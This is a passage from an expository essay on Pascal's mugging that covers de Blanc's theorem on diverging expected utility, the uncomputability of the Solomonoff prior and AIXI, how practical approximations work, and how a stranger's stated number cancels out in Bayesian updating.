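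A computation can only examine a finite part of an infinite sequence, so de Blanc adapts his condition on utility. He assumes that a program can read the beginning of a sequence and sometimes certify that the sequence's utility will be at least m, however it continues. If, for every m, the program can certify some beginning consistent with the history, then the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility is unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity, and if both conditions hold, it is undefined.

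Expected utility has no finite value after any finite history, however long. De Blanc's proof uses infinitely many environments that replay everything the agent has perceived so far and then deliver a sequence with a certified utility, regardless of what the agent does. The agent's record has probability 1 in each of these environments, so by Bayes' rule it cannot make any of them less probable.

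De Blanc thinks the most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares this to assuming that someone cares about their perception of their family and friends, but not about the people themselves. The mugger threatens people his victim will never see, so the 2009 theorem doesn't directly cover an agent that cares about them. The few-line proof does cover such an agent, because it assigns utility to outcomes, whether or not anyone observes them.

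The result also does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward under an algorithmic prior over environments. AIXI adds up discounted rewards from a finite set, so its total reward is bounded. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets the agent pursue other goals, but requires a continuous utility function and finite sets of actions and perceptions. Continuity means that as a history gets longer, the range of utilities still possible narrows towards a single value.

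Under these conditions utility has to be bounded. If it were unbounded, at least one of the finitely many possible next steps would always leave it unbounded, and following those steps forever would produce a history whose utility never settles. De Blanc's theorem therefore requires either infinitely many possible perceptions, such as a screen that can show a number of any size, or a discontinuous utility function, such as one that counts the good days before the first bad day and gives zero to a history with no bad days.

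A finite expected utility does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. Its utility never exceeds 1, but pressing one step later always earns more, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

### Objections to the theorem

Phil Goetz proposed a counterexample in *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong. He gave the i-th hypothesis in a list a probability of 3/4^i, limited the response to any action under that hypothesis to at most 2^i, and set utility equal to the response. The i-th term of the sum is then at most 3/2^i, so the expected utility is at most 3, even though the utility function has no upper limit.

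The arithmetic is correct, but the commenters pointed out that Goetz could not choose which hypotheses to include, because the theorem requires every computable function that agrees with the record. For example, if you change the responses of Goetz's fourth hypothesis to all the actions that the agent has not yet tried, the new function fits the record equally well. Goetz had left this function out, and he conceded the point.

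His example does show how much the theorem depends on the agent's open-mindedness. One commenter noted that the counterexample would work if an agent could assign zero probability to hypotheses whose only merit is that nothing has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011. Most people would dismiss that hypothesis, but it is hard to state a general rule that excludes it without also excluding something true.

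Another commenter thought the theorem was easy to oversell and called it "an artifact of the weird constraint" that one must be able to compute a lower bound for each program's probability without knowing whether the program is a meaningful hypothesis. The constraint does matter, because the sum would converge if we could divide each hypothesis's weight by the utility it predicts. To do that, however, we would have to find out what every program returns, including programs that may never halt, and the resulting prior would have no computable lower bound.

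I would not call the constraint weird, because any prior that uses a computable rule to assign probabilities based on program length satisfies it. Avoiding the theorem this way requires making a hypothesis less probable because of what is at stake, and that needs its own justification.

Other objections are based on physics. Goetz doubted that any agent could have an unbounded utility function in a finite universe, and a commenter dismissed the problem as "fantasy mathematics", arguing that we can ignore most of what happens after the heat death of the universe. However, the agent in the 2007 paper gets a single response to its action, so there is no distant future to ignore. The sum diverges because there are infinitely many hypotheses, and cutting off or discounting later times removes none of them. A finite universe would help only if the agent were certain of some limit on its size.

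### Ranking actions without a finite sum

Perhaps an agent could rank its actions even though their expected utilities are infinite. Suppose it considers hypotheses H1, H2, H3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action A yields 2 units of utility under H1, and its yield grows tenfold with each later hypothesis. Action B yields 1 unit under H1, and its yield grows fivefold with each later hypothesis. Both expected utilities are infinite, but A is better under every hypothesis, so it seems clear that the agent should choose A.

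That conclusion seems right but is fragile. Suppose A comes with a fee of a trillion units. A now gives a worse result than B under each of the first twelve hypotheses, which have a combined probability of 4,095/4,096. If the agent instead adds up the differences between A and B, the total is still infinite, so it should pay this fee or any larger finite one, which again means acting on remote possibilities with enormous stakes.

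Comparing the differences in utility between actions does not work in de Blanc's model. His own environments treat every untried action alike, so the differences are zero. But we can change the template so that an environment gives an enormous utility to action a and a fixed, ordinary utility to action b. This takes only a few more bits, so the same proof gives infinitely many hypotheses with a weighted difference of at least 1 in favour of a. Swapping the two actions gives infinitely many with a weighted difference of at least 1 in favour of b, so the sum of the differences is undefined.

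Stochastic dominance avoids sums. One action dominates another if, for every level of utility, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining*, a LessWrong discussion, mentions this as a way to rank prospects without relying on finite expectations. The rule leaves many pairs of actions unranked, and paying the mugger and refusing may well be one such pair. Keeping the five dollars makes a small good more likely, while paying supposedly makes an enormous good more likely, so neither choice dominates.

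According to the same discussion, an agent that uses expected utility where it is finite and another rule everywhere else can violate stochastic dominance or be vulnerable to a money pump. A money pump is a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

### De Blanc's own list of escapes

De Blanc ends the 2009 paper by asking which assumption to change. He suggests a utility function that depends on more than perceptions, an uncomputable utility function, a smaller set of hypotheses, or a bounded utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest approach. The first change would only mean that his theorem no longer applies. He says that whether the expected utility is then finite depends on the particular function, and the short proof shows that it often isn't.

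De Blanc uses Kolmogorov complexity as his example of an uncomputable utility function. An agent with this function values a sequence of perceptions at the length of the shortest program that generates it. This utility is unbounded, because only finitely many sequences have programs shorter than any given length, but de Blanc says every policy has a finite expected utility.

This is true for the harsh prior in his example. Program number i is about log2 i bits long, so the sequence it produces under a computable policy has complexity not much more than log2 i. The sum of 2^(−i) log2 i over all i is finite.

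Under the standard algorithmic prior, an uncomputable utility function does not necessarily have a finite expected value. Tadaki proved that the sum of K(s) × 2^(−K(s)) over all finite strings s is infinite. If the sum were finite, then by the argument used earlier for U, the prior would be at least as large as K(s) × 2^(−K(s)), up to a constant factor. K(s) would then have an upper limit, which it does not. The result also applies to sequences of perceptions, because an environment can output a finite string, mark where it ends, and then repeat one symbol forever.

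Some unbounded utility functions do have a finite expectation under the standard prior. Let T(n) be the combined weight of all outcomes numbered n or higher, and let U(n) = 1/√T(n). T(n) shrinks to zero as n grows, so U has no upper limit. Outcome n contributes its weight divided by √T(n) to the expected utility. This is at most the area under the curve 1/√x between T(n + 1) and T(n). These areas lie side by side between 0 and 1, where the total area under the curve is 2, so the expected utility is at most 2.

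This function grows so slowly that the utility of saving Graham's number of lives is below 50 million, since a program of about 50 bits outputs a number larger than Graham's. No program can compute the function, and the only apparent reason to value lives this way is to make the sum converge.

### Why this is a different problem from the mugging

Pascal's mugging requires someone to make a claim, but the expected utility sum diverges even for an agent alone, deciding whether to eat a sandwich. In some computable environments, eating it has enormous consequences, and no finite amount of experience rules out all such environments.

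An agent can also have either problem without the other. Suppose it considers only hypotheses of up to a million bits that produce a definite, finite outcome. There are finitely many of these, so every action has a finite expected utility. But if the mugger's story fits into a million bits, the threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people still outweighs the five dollars unless something offsets it. Now suppose an agent is certain that a stranger's words are no evidence about the consequences of paying. It will keep its money, but if it has a computable, unbounded utility function and an algorithmic prior, its expected utilities still diverge.

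Divergence undermines even the case for paying the mugger. That case compared the threat with the value of five dollars and assumed that the sums for paying and refusing were otherwise the same. If neither sum has a finite value, the agent cannot subtract one from the other and so has, in de Blanc's words, "no way to choose between policies using expected utility".

An agent that tried to do the calculation would never reach a stable answer. It might decide to pay after considering the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3 people, then consider the chance that another stranger around the corner will ask for the same five dollars to save a number of people written with five arrows. That could reverse the decision, and a third possibility could reverse it again. Ignoring hypotheses below some minimum probability would give an answer, but it would depend mostly on the hypotheses just above the cutoff, and a slightly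 lower cutoff could change it.

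## Why the prior cannot be computed, and what approximations do

An agent can avoid an infinite sum by ignoring all hypotheses above some length, but it still has to find out which of the remaining programs produce an outcome and how large that outcome is. No general procedure can determine this.

### A number with no short description

The Berry paradox concerns the phrase "the smallest positive integer that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words". The phrase has thirteen words, yet it seems to define that integer. One can escape the paradox by pointing out that "define" is vague. But Kolmogorov complexity has a precise definition, so the same reasoning becomes a proof that it cannot be computed.

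Suppose a program of a million bits could compute K(n) for every number n. We could add a loop that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, and outputs the first number with a complexity above two million. Such a number exists because only finitely many programs have two million bits or fewer. The loop takes a few thousand bits at most, including the figure "two million", so the whole program is just over a million bits long. But it outputs a number that no program of two million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so no million-bit program computes K. The same argument with a higher threshold rules out any longer program.

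K(n) cannot be found by running all programs and picking the shortest one that prints n, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can tell whether it will ever stop. A search can therefore prove that a number is simple, by finding a short program for it, but it cannot in general prove that a number is complex. Gregory Chaitin showed that mathematical proof has the same limit. Any set of axioms that proves only true statements has a complexity threshold that it cannot prove any particular number exceeds, although almost all numbers do. Otherwise a short program could search through the proofs, find a number proven to have no short program, and print it.

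The prior itself cannot be computed either. Suppose a program could compute the weight of any number to any accuracy. Another program could then search for the first number with a weight below 2^(−N). Describing that number takes a fixed number of bits for the search program, say 1,000, plus about 2 log2 N bits for N. With N = 2,000, the total is about 1,022 bits, so the number has a weight of at least 2^(−1022). But the search picked it because its weight was below 2^(−2000), which is a contradiction, so no program can compute the weights.

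### Approaching the prior from below

No program can compute the prior, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how a program can approach it. The program runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−n) to the estimate for x each time a program of n bits finishes printing x. To run infinitely many programs in parallel, it takes turns, running the first program for one step, then the first two for another step each, then the first three, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. The estimate never falls, and it eventually comes as close to the true weight as one likes.

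At any given moment, the amount still missing from the approximation is at most the combined weight of the inputs on which the machine has not yet halted. This bound never shrinks to zero, because the machine never halts on some of those inputs. No program can calculate a bound that does shrink to zero. If one could, we could compute the prior to any accuracy by waiting until the bound fell below the error we chose.

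Nobody knows, for example, whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts, and the exact value of BB(6) can't be determined until someone finds out. At about ten bits per state, the machine corresponds to a program of some 60 bits. Every estimate made so far omits its contribution to the weight of its output, which is about 2^(−60), or one in a quintillion, if it halts and zero if it doesn't.

### How uncomputable predictions and AIXI are

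Predictions are harder to approximate than the prior. The probability that the next digit is 1, given the digits so far, is the weight of the data followed by a 1, divided by the weight of the data alone. Both weights can only be approximated from below, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. Suppose programs that continue the data with a 1 have so far contributed 3 units of weight, and programs that continue it with a 0 have contributed 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is 3/4. If a slow program then finishes and adds 8 units to the weight for 0, the estimate drops to 1/4, and another slow program could raise it again.

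Leike and Hutter proved that these conditional probabilities are limit computable but cannot be approached from below. A quantity is limit computable if some program outputs a series of estimates that converges to it. One can stop the program at any time, and its latest estimate will be close if it has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a short proof that no program can approach the predictions from below. Suppose one could. A second program could then write ones until the first confirms that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because the predictor learns every computable pattern, including an endless run of ones. The second program then writes a 0, returns to writing ones until the first confirms the same thing again, writes another 0, and so on. Because a program generates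 this sequence, the predictor should learn it. But the predictor gave 1 a probability above one half at every one of the infinitely many zeros.

Ignoring programs whose output stops after finitely many digits removes the prior's probability that the sequence ends, but Leike and Hutter found that, on at least some universal machines, the resulting prior is not even limit computable. They argue that any ideal of learning or action should at least be limit computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer cannot approximate it.

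AIXI chooses actions as well as making predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program computes its choices, whatever universal machine defines its prior. If one did, a computable environment could run that program to predict each of AIXI's actions. The environment could give a reward of 0 as long as AIXI does what the program predicts, and a reward of 1 at every later step once AIXI does anything else. After enough zeros, AIXI would expect almost no reward from continuing to act as predicted. But the environment has a fixed positive weight w in AIXI's prior, so deviating has an expected value of at least w. AIXI would therefore deviate, contradicting the assumption that the program computes its choices.

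Even approximating AIXI requires changes to its definition. One obstacle is that when two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but discovering the tie can take an infinite amount of work. The other is that AIXI's original definition, for an agent with no fixed lifetime, counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another earns a tiny reward and the environment continues with no further rewards. An agent following that definition takes the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable version of AIXI by counting all rewards and accepting any action whose value is within a small ε of the best.

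AIXI's total reward is bounded, so a shortfall of ε is small compared with the range of possible values. The mugger's offer has no bounded range to compare a shortfall with.

### Two muggers and a growing time budget

Suppose two strangers, A and B, each ask for the agent's only five dollars and promise to save lives in return. Each program the agent considers represents the hypothesis that one of the strangers will keep his promise, and its output is the number of people he will save. The agent counts only programs that halt within its time budget. The lengths, running times and outputs below are made up.

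| Budget in steps | Program that has just halted | Lives saved | Weight × lives | Agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 20 bits, about A | 10^9 | About 950 | A |
| A million | 30 bits, about B | 10^15 | About 930,000 | B |
| 10^12 | 40 bits, about A | 10^30 | 9 × 10^17 | A |
| 10^24 | 50 bits, about B | 10^100 | 9 × 10^84 | B |

Each new program has about a thousandth of the weight of the previous one, but it affects the agent's choice more than everything counted before it. Adding the 50-bit program changes the agent's estimates of the weight of each outcome by less than one part in 10^15, yet it reverses the choice.

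If the agent never looks at programs longer than 50 bits, the reversals must stop, because only finitely many of these programs halt. But the budget it needs to be sure that the last of them has halted is a form of the Busy Beaver function, so no algorithm can set a large enough budget for every maximum length. If there is no maximum length, the sums can diverge, so the agent may have no final answer to approach.

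A real machine need not alternate so neatly. It might favour A at every budget, for instance if each hypothesis about B had a counterpart about A that ran faster and gave a larger payoff. The agent would not learn this just by running programs for longer.

The usual assurance about approximations is that small errors in the inputs cause small errors in the result. For expected utility this follows from a simple inequality:

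error in expected utility ≤ (largest size of any utility) × (sum of the errors in the probabilities)

If all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the errors in the probabilities add up to one millionth, the expected utility is wrong by at most one millionth. If utility is unbounded, the error in expected utility has no such limit. An error of 10^(−301) in the probability of a threat to 3↑↑4 people changes the expected number of deaths by a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

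Knowing every probability to within a factor of two would help the agent only a little. It needs to know whether refusing makes the deaths more or less probable than paying does, and if the two probabilities differ by less than a factor of two, the estimates could put them in the wrong order. Approximating the prior from below doesn't guarantee even that accuracy, since an outcome's estimated weight is zero until the first program that produces it halts.

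### A few hundred bits

The choice of universal machine causes a similar problem, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. By the invariance theorem, description lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant, which might be 300 bits. Whether 300 bits is a lot depends on the agent's task.

The choice of machine makes very little difference to prediction. A common measure of a predictor's error is logarithmic loss, which is one bit when the predictor gave probability 1/2 to what happened, two bits when it gave 1/4, and so on. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) explains that the total loss of a predictor based on one machine exceeds that of a predictor based on another by at most the length of the program that lets the first machine imitate the second. If that program is 300 bits long, the extra loss is at most 300 bits over the whole sequence, however long it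 is, or an average of at most 0.0003 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

The same constant can change a weight in a single decision by a factor of 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Suppose a mugger threatens a googol people, and his story takes 400 bits to describe on one machine and 100 bits on another. The expected number of deaths is about 4 × 10^(−21) on the first machine and 8 × 10^69 on the second, so only an agent using the second machine hands over its five dollars.

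With 3↑↑↑↑3 people at stake, a 300-bit change in program length makes no noticeable difference to the size of the threat, but it can change whether refusing or paying seems more likely to kill them. On one machine, the shortest program for a world where refusing kills these people may be 100 bits shorter than the shortest program for a world where paying kills them. On another machine, it may be 100 bits longer. An agent using the first machine then thinks refusing is about 10^30 times as likely to kill them as paying, while an agent using the second thinks paying is about 10^30 times as likely to kill them as refusing.

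The constant is fixed only once we have chosen the two machines. Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence, the difference in complexity between two machines "can be literally anything" if we choose the machines afterwards. Some choices can also mislead an agent permanently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", devised by Leike and Hutter, under which AIXI strongly believes that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI may then never learn to act well, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out that the belief is false. If the policy is to pay every stranger who asks, AIXI may keep paying because it expects zero reward forever if it refuses.

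Averaging over all universal machines instead of picking one still requires someone to choose the weights, and different weights can lead to a different prior. Young proved that any such weighted average is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that Solomonoff's prior depends on the machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders commonly answer the first objection by saying that the predictions of different machines converge as data accumulate, and the second by saying that we can approximate the prior. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers at once.

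The convergence reply relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If every event with positive probability under one prior also has positive probability under the other, then their largest disagreement about any event shrinks to zero as we update both on the same data. The theorem applies to the Solomonoff priors of any two machines, once we rescale them into proper probabilities, because neither is ever smaller than the other by more than a constant factor. The convergence happens with probability 1, which allows exceptions, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

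The approximation reply is to stop the search for short programs after a fixed time and use the best ones found. Suppose this gives a prior that a program can compute. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. We can construct one by choosing, at each step, the digit that the prior makes less likely given the digits so far (either will do if they are equally likely). Each digit then has a probability of at most 1/2, so the first n digits together have a probability of at most 2^(−n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Since a program can compute the prior, a program can also produce the sequence.

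For a prior that treats every digit as a fair coin toss, this recipe can produce an endless string of zeros. Another computable prior could give that string a high probability. Each computable prior must rule out some sequence, but different priors may rule out different ones, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies.

Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair, and another gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to a coin that always lands on zero. After twenty zeros, the second agent considers the rigged coin more than a million times as likely as the fair one, and expects zeros forever. The first agent still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, and considers an endless run of zeros impossible. Both have seen the same evidence, and more zeros would increase their disagreement. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalizes this result.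 If one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to shared evidence pushing the two towards maximal disagreement.

The priors that converge are uncomputable, so no machine can use them, and computable priors may never converge. Even two approximations of the same prior, on the same universal machine, can disagree forever. One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would mean assuming in advance that certain computable patterns will never occur, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

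### How defenders reply

A referee suggested to Neth that an agent's real probabilities might be those of an uncomputable prior, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating and reporting them. It then wouldn't matter if the tools failed to converge, just as an inaccurate calculator doesn't change the sum. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have such a prior. He doubts that one can, because it seems plausible that any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. He leaves open what makes it true that an agent has one prior rather than another.

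Solomonoff defended his theory in 1997 as a "gold standard". On this view, it is like other ideals of rationality that no human could meet, and more computing power brings us closer to it. Sterkenburg objects that the predictor must at some point stop calculating and announce a prediction. If it stops according to a computable rule, it becomes a computable predictor and fails on some computable sequence. If it doesn't, we can't compute the approximation. He also objects that the ideal gives little guidance about which approximation to choose, since every computable method counts as one for some choice of universal machine and limits. He thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible.

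Sterkenburg objects that arguing for one universal machine as the most natural looks very much like arguing for a particular set of assumptions about the world, and the universal prior was supposed to make these unnecessary. Subjective Bayesians, who think that a prior simply expresses a person's beliefs, willingly make such assumptions. Neth says the dilemma gives them no new problem.

The prior is easier to defend as a gold standard for prediction than for the mugging. A predictor with more time can detect more patterns, and an error in its probabilities does limited harm if its tasks have limited stakes. With unbounded stakes, an agent whose probabilities are extremely close to the ideal ones can still make the opposite choice.

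### What practical approximations do

Programmers who approximate the prior usually replace the set of all programs with something more manageable. Neth's example is a 2011 system by Joel Veness and colleagues that uses context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits. The system averages over all trees up to a maximum depth and gives smaller trees more weight. It can calculate this average exactly and quickly because no tree can run forever. But the trees can't represent an instruction such as "repeat this exponentiation 7.6 trillion times", so the system's hypotheses don't include the short descriptions that produce the mugger's numbers.

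*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) stays closer to Solomonoff's idea. It describes neural networks trained on sequences generated by universal Turing machines, which expose the networks to a very broad range of patterns. The results suggest that such data can teach networks universal prediction strategies, although standard training methods may not let a network use all the computing ability it has in theory. Sterkenburg cites this work as an example of the usual approach, which limits the number of steps a program may run and ignores anything it would print after that.

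AIXI's planning also needs an approximation, because it considers every possible sequence of actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that avoids this exhaustive search by learning to predict its own actions and gradually improving its estimates of their value. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for linear improvements in performance.

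Recent papers disagree on whether language models already approximate Solomonoff's method. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats a language model as one particular Turing machine, since even its random word choices come from a deterministic generator. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view. Young thinks the comparison leaves out training, because Solomonoff's method predicts how a single sequence continues, whereas a language model learns from a large collection of separate texts. Young's hierarchical version of the method starts with a prior over universal machines and updates it on such a collection, but it assumes unlimited computing power.

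Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who sampled the parameters of neural networks at random and looked at which functions the networks computed. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, much like in Solomonoff's prior. But they measured complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated stretches, and Sterkenburg warns against treating this as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. The difference matters for the mugging because the decimal digits of 3↑↑4 presumably contain few long repetitions, so a Lempel-Ziv compressor would shorten them about as much as random digits. A prior based on it would give 3↑↑4, written out in digits, far less weight than a 39-bit program gives it.

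Theorists are also looking for conditions that would make a restricted version of the ideal practical. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows how to predict sequences efficiently if one can feasibly estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. With a fixed time limit, this quantity can be computed in principle by running every short program until its time is up, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length.

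It is unclear whether anyone has tested such a system on enormous stakes. These projects aim to predict sequences or to collect limited rewards, and a system could do both well without weighing five dollars against a minute chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. A proper test would need an agent that can reason about such a number from its definition rather than its digits, and a utility function that keeps growing with the number of lives.

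## What a stranger's statement does to the complexity penalty

The algorithmic prior gives every number a weight before anyone has mentioned it. Once the mugger mentions his number, an agent that follows Bayes' rule must treat his words as evidence. This evidence can cancel all of the complexity penalty that comes from the number, leaving only the part that comes from his powers.

A few ordinary words can be strong evidence. *Strong Evidence is Common* gives the example of its author, Mark Xu, telling someone his name. If one person in a million is called Mark Xu, and the listener would now bet at 20 to 1 that this is the name on his driving licence, the answer had a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, adds that one can count on such strong evidence only when sources are mostly honest and priors are tiny. People rarely lie about their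 names, but strangers who claim magic powers are usually lying, so the agent needs a calculation that allows for liars.

### Numbered tickets and white balls

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did this calculation two centuries ago. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he imagines an urn with a thousand numbered tickets. Someone draws one, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces number 79.

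If the witness is telling the truth, 79 came out (1/1000) and he is honest (9/10), which has a probability of 9/10,000. If he is lying, another ticket came out (999/1000), he chose to lie (1/10), and he picked 79 from the 999 tickets he could falsely name (1/999), which has a probability of 1/10,000. The announcement is therefore true with probability 9/10, the same as the probability that he is honest. The 1/1000 chance of drawing 79 doesn't lower this probability, because a liar was just as unlikely to name 79.

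In *De la probabilité des témoignages*, Laplace proves that the number of tickets does not affect the probability that the witness's announcement is true, provided the witness cannot misread the ticket. If he reads it correctly with probability r and is honest with probability p, the probability that the announcement is true is close to p × r when there are many tickets.

He gets a very different answer for an urn with 999 black balls and one white ball. When the same witness announces white, he is right with probability 9/1008, or less than 1 percent. A witness who sees a black ball and lies can only say "white", so nothing offsets the rarity of the white ball.

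The mugger's claim combines the two cases. His powers are like the white ball, because anyone who lies about having them tells the same lie. The number of people he threatens is like the ticket, because a liar has to choose it from many possible numbers.

### The number cancels

Let T_n be the hypothesis that the stranger can and will kill n people if the agent refuses, F the hypothesis that he has no powers, and D the event that he names n. Suppose for now that either kind of stranger is bound to make some threat, so that only the number is news. Bayes' rule gives

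odds of T_n against F after D = [P(T_n) / P(F)] × [P(D given T_n) / P(D given F)]

Four quantities go into this formula:

1. P(T_n) is about 2^(−M) × 2^(−K(n)), where M is the number of bits that describe the stranger's powers and intentions. (A shorter description of the whole world would only make this larger.)
2. P(F) is close to 1, since hardly any strangers have magic powers.
3. P(D given T_n) is close to 1 if a stranger who is going to kill n people announces the true number.
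4. P(D given F) is about 2^(−K(n)) if liars name each number about as often as the prior suggests.

The factor 2^(−K(n)) appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so

odds of T_n against F after D ≈ 2^(−M)

The fourth assumption is less arbitrary than it looks, because the agent also uses programs to model liars. A program for a world where a powerless stranger says n has to contain the information that produces n, just as a program for T_n does. The program for T_n specifies n once, for the stranger's words, and needs only a short additional instruction to use the same number for the killing.

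A Solomonoff prediction is a ratio of two weights. Jan Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this ratio always exists because every finite sequence has a positive weight. Here the denominator is the weight of the data up to and including the stranger's statement of n, and the numerator is the weight of the same data followed by what he does next. The bits that specify n reduce both weights by the same factor.

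Suppose the powers take 332 bits to describe, the length that offsets a googol lives, and the number takes 50 bits. The prior of T_n is then 2^(−382), or about 10^(−115). A liar names n with probability 2^(−50), or about 10^(−15), so the odds after the statement are about 10^(−100). The odds would be the same if the number took 500 or five million bits to describe.

The rarity of such threats is also evidence. If only one powerless stranger in a billion ever makes one, hearing it can multiply the odds by a further billion, to 10^(−91). The forum post *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* puts this factor at less than a hundred if a philosopher tries the trick at a philosophical event, and at most a few billion if only one person in the world has thought of it, neither of which is enough to make the mugger believable.

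One commenter on that post gives an informal version of the cancellation. He argues that a mugger who can kill any number of people can kill 3↑↑↑↑3 of them as easily as he can say the number, so he is about as likely to kill that many as to be making the number up. This is right about the number, but it assumes that the mugger has the powers, which still take M bits to specify.

Solomonoff's method is guaranteed to learn the truth by observing one world for a long time. The guarantee doesn't cover a single prediction compared across many worlds, each with a different n, so it doesn't conflict with the odds being independent of n. We can also write the required program explicitly. It stores n, announces it, waits for the reply, and carries out the threat if the reply is no. Only the stored number changes from one threat to the next.

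### When liars have a favourite number

Real liars don't choose numbers according to the algorithmic prior. In the same comments, one participant notes that invented numbers tend to be round, while the true number of people in some universe would probably look random. People often say that a company is worth a billion dollars, although no company is likely to be worth exactly that much. On this view, naming a number like 3↑↑↑3 makes the mugger less credible than naming one with no pattern would.

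Laplace's urn shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the witness has a stake in number 79, and when he lies he names it one time in nine instead of one time in 999. That lie is now 111 times as likely, and the probability that 79 really came out falls from 90 percent to 7.5 percent. Laplace also says that nobody would believe a man who reported throwing a hundred dice that all landed on the same face. A particular list of a hundred mixed results would be no more probable in advance, but a liar wouldn't choose to report it.

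Suppose liars favor the mugger's number and name it one time in ten. The prior of T_n is still 10^(−115), but dividing it by 1/10 instead of 10^(−15) gives odds of about 10^(−114). This assumption about liars removes nearly all the credibility the mugger gained by naming the number. But if the number is 3↑↑↑3, dividing it by 10^114 makes no practical difference.

Suspicion cannot do much more than this. By Bayes' rule, the probability of T_n after the statement is

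P(T_n given D) = P(T_n) × P(D given T_n) / P(D)

P(D) is a probability and so cannot exceed 1. Therefore

P(T_n given D) ≥ P(T_n) × P(D given T_n)

Even if every liar always named this number, the probability of T_n would stay at about its prior value, as long as an honest stranger would name it too. For a number with a short definition, the prior is already far above 1/n, so the product of n and the probability is enormous both before and after the mugger speaks.

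One could instead argue that the other factor, P(D given T_n), is small. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, a reader suggests that someone who could break the laws of reality would have better uses for that power than asking for spare change, so the request might even count against the claim. But to offset 3↑↑↑3, the chance that such a person would make the request would have to be around 1 in 3↑↑↑3. It can't be that small under the algorithmic prior, because we can add the request to the hypothesis. "He has the powers, asks for five dollars, names n and means it" takes perhaps a few thousand more bits than "he has the powers", and P(D given T_n) is then 1. An odd motive therefore adds to M, but a few thousand bits are negligible next to 3↑↑↑3.

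Laplace argued against Pascal's wager itself by considering what liars prefer to say. He compared a witness who promises infinitely many happy lives to one who announces that the highest ticket was drawn from an enormous urn, and who strongly wants people to believe it. Suppose there are N tickets, the witness is honest nine times in ten, and when he lies he names the highest ticket half the time. The announcement is then true with probability about 18/N. Multiplying this by N happy lives gives about 18 lives, however large N is. Laplace concluded that the infinity disappears from the product and that Pascal's argument fails.

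The calculation is correct, but it depends on every ticket having the same prior of 1/N. The algorithmic prior gives 3↑↑↑3 a weight of at least 2^(−52), so the liars' preference for that number can't make the claim nearly improbable enough. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky attributes the trouble to the prior, not to believing whatever the mugger says. In his view, the prior doesn't give a very large universe a correspondingly tiny probability, so any evidence at all can tip the calculation.

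Another reader of that post said that a threat to kill ten people would worry him very slightly less than a threat to kill one, a threat to kill a thousand about ten times less, and a threat to kill a million not at all. Yudkowsky replied that he was willing to consider probabilities that small, but that Solomonoff's method doesn't produce them. He also mentioned the physicists who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't skip the calculation by assuming that so many deaths must be improbable, because the harm an event would cause doesn't make it less likely.

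*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* also concludes that if the prior doesn't fall fast enough as n grows, the agent has a reason to give money to strangers who have never threatened anyone. With 3↑↑↑3 people at stake, the agent hardly needs the mugger's statement to conclude that they outweigh five dollars. At most, the agent learns from it which action to take.

### A million bits read aloud

The statement matters much more for a number with no short definition. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky suggests tossing a coin twenty times and writing down the result. Anyone who does this rightly believes in a sequence that had a probability of less than one in a million beforehand. The same thing happens when a stranger reads out a long number.

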